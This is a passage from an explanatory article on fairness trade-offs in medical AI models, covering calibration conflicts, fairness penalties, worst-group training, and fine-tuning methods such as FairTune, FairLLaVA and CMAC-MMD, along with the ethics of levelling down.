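| False positive rate | 34% | 9% |

A healthy person in group A is nearly four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B, and fine-tuning cannot change this ratio while the other two figures stay fixed.

The developer can equalise the false positive rates by giving up either equal PPV or equal sensitivity. If both groups have a false positive rate of 34 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the PPV in group B falls to 21 percent, so about four in five positive predictions in that group are wrong. If both groups have a false positive rate of 9 percent and a PPV of 50 percent, sensitivity in group A falls to 21 percent, and the model misses 238 of the group's 300 sick patients.

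All three measures can be equal between the two groups only if the disease is equally common in both or the model never raises a false alarm. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a paper on the ethics of medical AI, Grote and Keeling (2022) conclude that developers will have to decide which errors matter more.

Calibration conflicts with equal scores in a similar way. A well-calibrated model's average predicted risk in a group equals the share of the group with the disease. If the average prediction is m₁ among sick patients and m₀ among healthy ones, then

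p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation holds in both groups only when m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which means the model is perfect.

These results depend on recorded disease rates, so missed diagnoses can create part of the conflict. The arithmetic also doesn't rule out having both equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups, or raising AUROC for one group without worsening performance for another.

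### The cost in calibration

Yang and colleagues found the calibration conflict in their chest X-ray models, some of which they had trained to close gaps between groups. For the label "no finding", models with smaller gaps in false positive rate tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age groups, −0.73 for the sexes and −0.64 for racial groups. Models with smaller error-rate gaps also had worse F1 scores and average precision, which summarises across thresholds the share of positive calls that are right.

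Uneven calibration matters when staff read the predicted risk itself. If a model predicts a 20 percent risk for patients in two groups, but 30 percent of those patients are ill in the first group and 10 percent in the second, a doctor who treats them alike will undertreat the first group or overtreat the second. Recalibrating the model within each group would correct the predicted risks, but using the same threshold for both groups would then generally bring back the gap in error rates.

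A correlation doesn't measure the size of the trade-off, however. Some of these models may have nearly equal error rates and only slightly uneven calibration.

### Penalising differences between groups

A developer can try to force equality by adding a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

When the penalty weight λ is zero, the model is trained as usual. With a larger λ, training trades more accuracy for a smaller difference between groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested such penalties in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. One kind of penalty compares predicted risks between groups for all patients, another only for patients who had the outcome, and a third separately for patients with and without the outcome.

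The penalties worsened several performance measures within nearly every group. In a poster on the same study, Pfohl and colleagues report that the penalties also created calibration differences between groups. The largest of their three databases covered about 8 million patients, so a shortage of data can't be the main explanation.

The penalty that compares all patients unavoidably causes some harm when outcomes differ between groups. In Stanford records that the same researchers used later, 24.2 percent of Black patients and 17.6 percent of Asian patients stayed in hospital for at least a week, so a model that predicts the same average risk for both groups must be wrong about at least one. The other two penalties don't require equal average predictions, but a network can satisfy them by discarding information that it uses well for one group and badly for another. The groups' scores then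 become more similar because predictions for the better-served group have got worse.

These models were trained from scratch on health records. The results give reason for caution about penalties in general, but they don't settle how a penalty works in fine-tuning, where the network has already learned useful patterns and the new dataset is small.

### Training for the worst-served group

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to improve results for whichever group had the worst ones, rather than make results equal across groups. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions using three US hospital databases. They compared pooled training, the baseline, with four alternatives: training separately for each group, sampling equally from every group, choosing the model version with the best worst-group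 result, and giving most weight during training to whichever group has the highest error.

The alternatives rarely beat pooled training for any group. One exception was calibration in the model that predicts deaths at Stanford. With pooled training, calibration error was 0.0065 for Black patients, compared with 0.0027 overall. Equal sampling reduced the error for Black patients by 0.0035.

Which group the same model serves worst depends on the measure, so "worst-served" needs a definition. White patients had the lowest AUROC of any racial group, at 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Black patients and 0.84 for the others. The order was different again for average prediction error, because this error tends to be higher in groups where more patients die. A method that favours the worst-served group could therefore favour either White or Black patients.

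The study could have missed moderate improvements. About 160 of the 8,189 Black patients in the Stanford data died, and the researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing. With only about 40 deaths among Black patients in the test set, the 95 percent interval for AUROC in this group ran from 0.77 to 0.87. Pfohl and colleagues also note that their large datasets may not show benefits that would appear in small or very unbalanced ones. Fine-tuning helped most under those conditions in the cancer studies. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more patients or better measurements, and suggest that pretraining and transfer learning may help when a group's sample is too small.

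Another 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues judged models by net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. If doctors would accept nine false alarms to find one case, each false alarm subtracts a ninth of a case. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that adding fairness terms to training typically did not increase net benefit, and that the study recommended training normally and adjusting the decision threshold afterwards.

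### Fine-tuning with equality built in

*FairTune*, a 2023 method by Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (not the later heart-rate study of the same name), is based on the observation that large image models can memorise their training images. A model that does so has a perfect AUROC on those images for every group, so a penalty on the training-data gap has nothing to correct, and the gap appears only on new patients.

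FairTune therefore uses a separate set of patients to decide which parts of the network to fine-tune. The network has 12 blocks, each with three kinds of component that can be trained or frozen, which gives 36 choices. A search program proposes a combination of choices, fine-tunes the model, measures the AUROC of the worst-served group in the separate set and uses the result to choose the next combination.

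Across 14 comparisons on seven image datasets, the worst-served group's average AUROC was 0.767 with ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.831 with FairTune. The average gap between groups fell from 0.046 to 0.036. The worst-served group gained in all 14 comparisons, but the gap widened in four of them because the other group gained more.

Only one comparison concerned race. It used eye images from glaucoma research, and its results show how little the gap reveals by itself. (The AUROC for the best-served group is the worst group's AUROC plus the gap.)

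| Training | Worst-served racial group | Best-served racial group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.674 | 0.743 | 0.069 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.727 | 0.800 | 0.073 |
| Last layer only | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.046 |
| Penalty on using group information | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.033 |
| FairTune | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.065 |

The penalty produced the smallest gap between the groups, but both groups did better with FairTune or when the researchers trained only the last layer. Part of FairTune's advantage may come from a longer search. On one skin dataset, FairTune took 48 GPU hours, compared with 14 for carefully tuned ordinary fine-tuning.

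Newer methods work on models that combine images and text. *FairLLaVA*, the report-writing model, alternates between two training steps. The first trains a small classifier to predict the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal numbers. The second freezes the classifier and adjusts the LoRA tables until the predictions match the right patient no better than a randomly chosen one, while still training the model to write reports.

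A developer can trade some overall accuracy for a smaller racial gap by choosing which layers the classifier uses. With the middle layer, the overall RadGraph-F1 score was 28.5 and the racial gap was 3.5 points. With an average of early, middle and late layers, the overall score rose to 29.9, but the gap widened to 4.5 points.

The racial gap also depends on which characteristics the model is trained to hide. The researchers compared racial groups within the same sex and age band, using the GREEN score for clinical errors. The gap was 6.3 points in the existing model, LLaVA-Rad, and 4.8 in FairLLaVA. A version trained to hide only age had a gap of 6.4, so hiding age alone did not reduce the racial gap. In the earlier comparison, which did not match patients by age and sex, FairLLaVA had a larger racial gap in GREEN than LLaVA-Rad. The matched results suggest that this was partly due to differences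 in age and sex between the racial groups.

FairLLaVA made performance more equal across patient groups. Its overall GREEN score fell by only 1.5 points on the Boston X-rays and rose by 0.2 on a Spanish collection, where the researchers corrected for age and sex.

*FairMed-VLM* combines fine-tuning with two fairness terms. It reports that average accuracy across six imaging benchmarks rose from 73.1 to 78.3 percent and the demographic parity gap fell from 14.2 to 6.2 percent. But demographic parity compares only the share of each group that the model flags. If a disease is twice as common in one group, an accurate model should flag a larger share of that group, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily better for patients.

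### The August 2026 framework

Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (27 August 2026) described a training framework, newly published in *npj Digital Medicine*, that narrows gaps in missed diagnoses without reducing overall accuracy. The primary paper, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), was first released as a preprint.

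Their method, CMAC-MMD, fine-tunes a model that compares an image with written descriptions of the possible diagnoses and picks the closest match. For each training image, it calculates a margin:

margin = similarity to the correct description − similarity to the closest wrong one

A large positive margin means the model's prediction is correct and confident, and a margin near zero means the prediction is uncertain. The training objective adds a penalty when the distribution of margins differs between groups. Comparing whole distributions reveals differences that averages would hide, such as a group with the usual average margin but many uncertain predictions. The method requires patients' group labels during training but not in the clinic.

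Zhang and colleagues tested it on skin lesions and on glaucoma. The gap is the difference in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Test | AUROC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC, CMAC-MMD | Gap, ordinary fine-tuning | Gap, CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.94 | 0.97 | 50 points | 26 points |
| Skin, outside dataset | 0.77 | 0.76 | 23 points | 15 points |
| Glaucoma | 0.71 | 0.72 | 41 points | 31 points |

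The gap narrowed in all three tests, and AUROC hardly changed in two of them. For skin lesions, the much simpler method of giving more weight to small groups during training did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.97 and a gap of 28 points.

The skin results can't show gaps between ethnic groups, because the six patient groups combine only age and sex. The glaucoma data include race, which the researchers reduced to White and non-White and combined with age and sex to make eight groups.

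Zhang and colleagues also list the missed cases in each group, but these counts don't match the reported gaps. By these counts, the skin cancer gap fell from 28 points before fine-tuning to 20 after, while the glaucoma gap rose slightly, from 30 to 32. Some of the counts may be wrong, since they include 226 non-White men under 60 in the glaucoma test set, although the paper reports only 162 in the entire dataset.

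If the counts are roughly right, misses still fell in all 14 groups. Overall, missed skin cancers fell from 64 to 46 out of 379, and missed glaucoma cases from 549 to 521 out of 721. The change in some groups is tiny. The skin test set included only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and 8 in men of that age, so one more correct diagnosis among those men raises their sensitivity by 12.5 points.

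The glaucoma counts also suggest that there was little racial gap to close. Sensitivity rose from 24 to 27 percent for White patients and from 24 to 28 percent for non-White patients. The large differences were between age groups. At this threshold, the model missed more than 70 percent of glaucoma cases among both White and non-White patients, so its similar sensitivity for the two groups is no reason to use it for screening.

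In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the skin images in the ordinary way. AUROC rose in all eight, but the sensitivity gap widened in seven. This supports the sceptics' warning that fine-tuning can increase gaps, but at least one model was weak to begin with, and weak models can have small gaps. Its AUROC rose by 0.43, so it must have started at 0.57 or lower.

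### When every group can gain

Whether two groups can both gain depends on how far the current model is from the best performance the data allow. A model that has memorised a small training set performs worse than it could for everyone, so choosing better layers to train can help both groups, as it did with FairTune. CMAC-MMD's penalty may have helped in the same way, since the skin model had only about 6,000 training images. Pfohl and colleagues' pooled models were trained on much larger datasets and probably had less room to improve this way.

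New data can also help everyone, as in the Alzheimer's study by Petersen and colleagues. They stress that some groups need better data as well as more data. For example, ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be less clear, and fluctuating hormone levels can make some diagnoses harder in women unless the model has hormone measurements.

If a single model has to compromise between groups, the hospital can use whichever model works best for each group. According to *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024), this maximises both the total net benefit and the net benefit of the worst-served group. The gains without loss claimed in the 2024 genetic study relied on the same approach, since Europeans kept their own model.

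This no longer works when the groups compete for limited care. Suppose a clinic can examine 100 patients a week and chooses those with the highest predicted risk, down to 30 percent. To serve group B better, it gives ten places to group B patients with a 20 percent risk instead of group A patients with a 30 percent risk. On average, it finds two more cases in group B and three fewer in group A. Perfectly calibrated predictions would not remove this trade-off, because the clinic would still have only 100 appointments. The net-benefit study proposes plotting the thresholds at which neither the total benefit nor the worst-served group's benefit can rise without lowering the other, so that decision-makers can see how much of one they give up for the other.

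### Levelling down and the alternatives

The ethical choice is harder when a developer can achieve equal performance only by missing more disease in one group. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick patients, and the disease is harder to see in group B's images. The developer can choose from three models.

| Model | Found in A | Found in B | Missed in total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
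| Equal | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Compromise | 70 | 65 | 65 | 5 |

Supporters of **strict equality** argue that people of every ethnicity have an equal claim to a correct diagnosis. If a model misses more disease in one ethnic group than in another, people in that group bear a greater risk because of their ethnicity. On this view, the gap is unjust, and a model without it is fairer.

Taken alone, this argument supports the equal model, even though that model misses 20 more people in group A and finds nobody new in group B. Making one group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. *FairTune* describes the extreme case, in which performance falls to zero for both groups and the gap disappears. A supporter of equality can avoid this conclusion by treating equality as one value among several, but then has to say how many more missed diagnoses they would accept for a smaller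 gap.

Critics of levelling down, including Petersen and colleagues, would rather **improve predictions for the worst-served group**. They value a model for what it does for patients. Making predictions worse for one group without improving them for another harms some patients and helps none, which they say breaks a doctor's duties to do good and avoid harm. They argue that the patients with the worst predictions have the strongest claim to improvement, so the developer should choose the model that serves them best.

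In the example, that rule selects the compromise model, which finds five more sick patients in group B than the current model but misses ten more in group A. Someone who wanted to minimise missed disease would keep the current model. Without the compromise model, the current and equal models would tie under the rule, since both find 60 people in group B. The rule therefore needs a tie-breaker, such as choosing the model that performs better for the other groups. This prevents levelling down but still allows a large loss for one group in exchange for a small gain for another.

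Grote and Keeling defend models that work better for disadvantaged groups. Most medical models advise a doctor, who makes the final decision, so they argue that a patient has a complaint about fairness only if that decision is unfair. Since a model's bias can offset a doctor's opposite bias, a hospital may use an unequal model if the final decisions are fair.

Grote and Keeling use the example of an algorithm by Pierson and colleagues that estimates knee pain from X-rays. The scale doctors usually use to grade such X-rays was developed in a White British population and explains little of the additional pain that Black patients report. The algorithm learned from patients' own reports of pain, and 20 percent of those patients were Black. Grote and Keeling assume for the sake of argument that the algorithm is more accurate for Black patients and the doctor is more accurate for White patients.

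| Who decides | Accuracy for Black patients | Accuracy for White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70% | 90% |
| Algorithm alone | 90% | 70% |
| Average of their judgements | 80% | 80% |
| Whoever is more confident | 90% | 90% |

Averaging the doctor's and the algorithm's judgments makes accuracy equal for Black and White patients, but White patients lose ten points of accuracy compared with seeing the doctor alone. Letting whichever is more confident decide helps Black patients without harming White patients, but only if both the doctor and the algorithm are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. Grote and Keeling also consider sending Black patients to the algorithm and White patients to the doctor, which would give the same accuracy, but they reject this as degrading.

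In the three-model example, their answer depends on what doctors do after seeing the model's prediction. If doctors give group B another test and find 20 of the 40 patients the current model missed, 80 patients are found in each group and the gap in the model's own results is acceptable. If doctors only follow the model, the final decisions are unequal and this defence of the gap fails.

Levelling down can also happen at this later stage. Grote and Keeling's example measures the fairness of final decisions by comparing accuracy or error rates, and doctors could equalise these by missing 20 more sick patients in group A. Their broader standard for dividing work between doctors and algorithms counts against this because it includes patients' health and satisfaction as well as fairness. However, it doesn't specify how much harm to patients' health a hospital may accept for a fairer result.

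Hospitals also can't rely on doctors to correct a model's bias. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance widened primary care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. A hospital that defends an unequal model on Grote and Keeling's grounds would need to compare doctors' final diagnoses in each group with and without the model.
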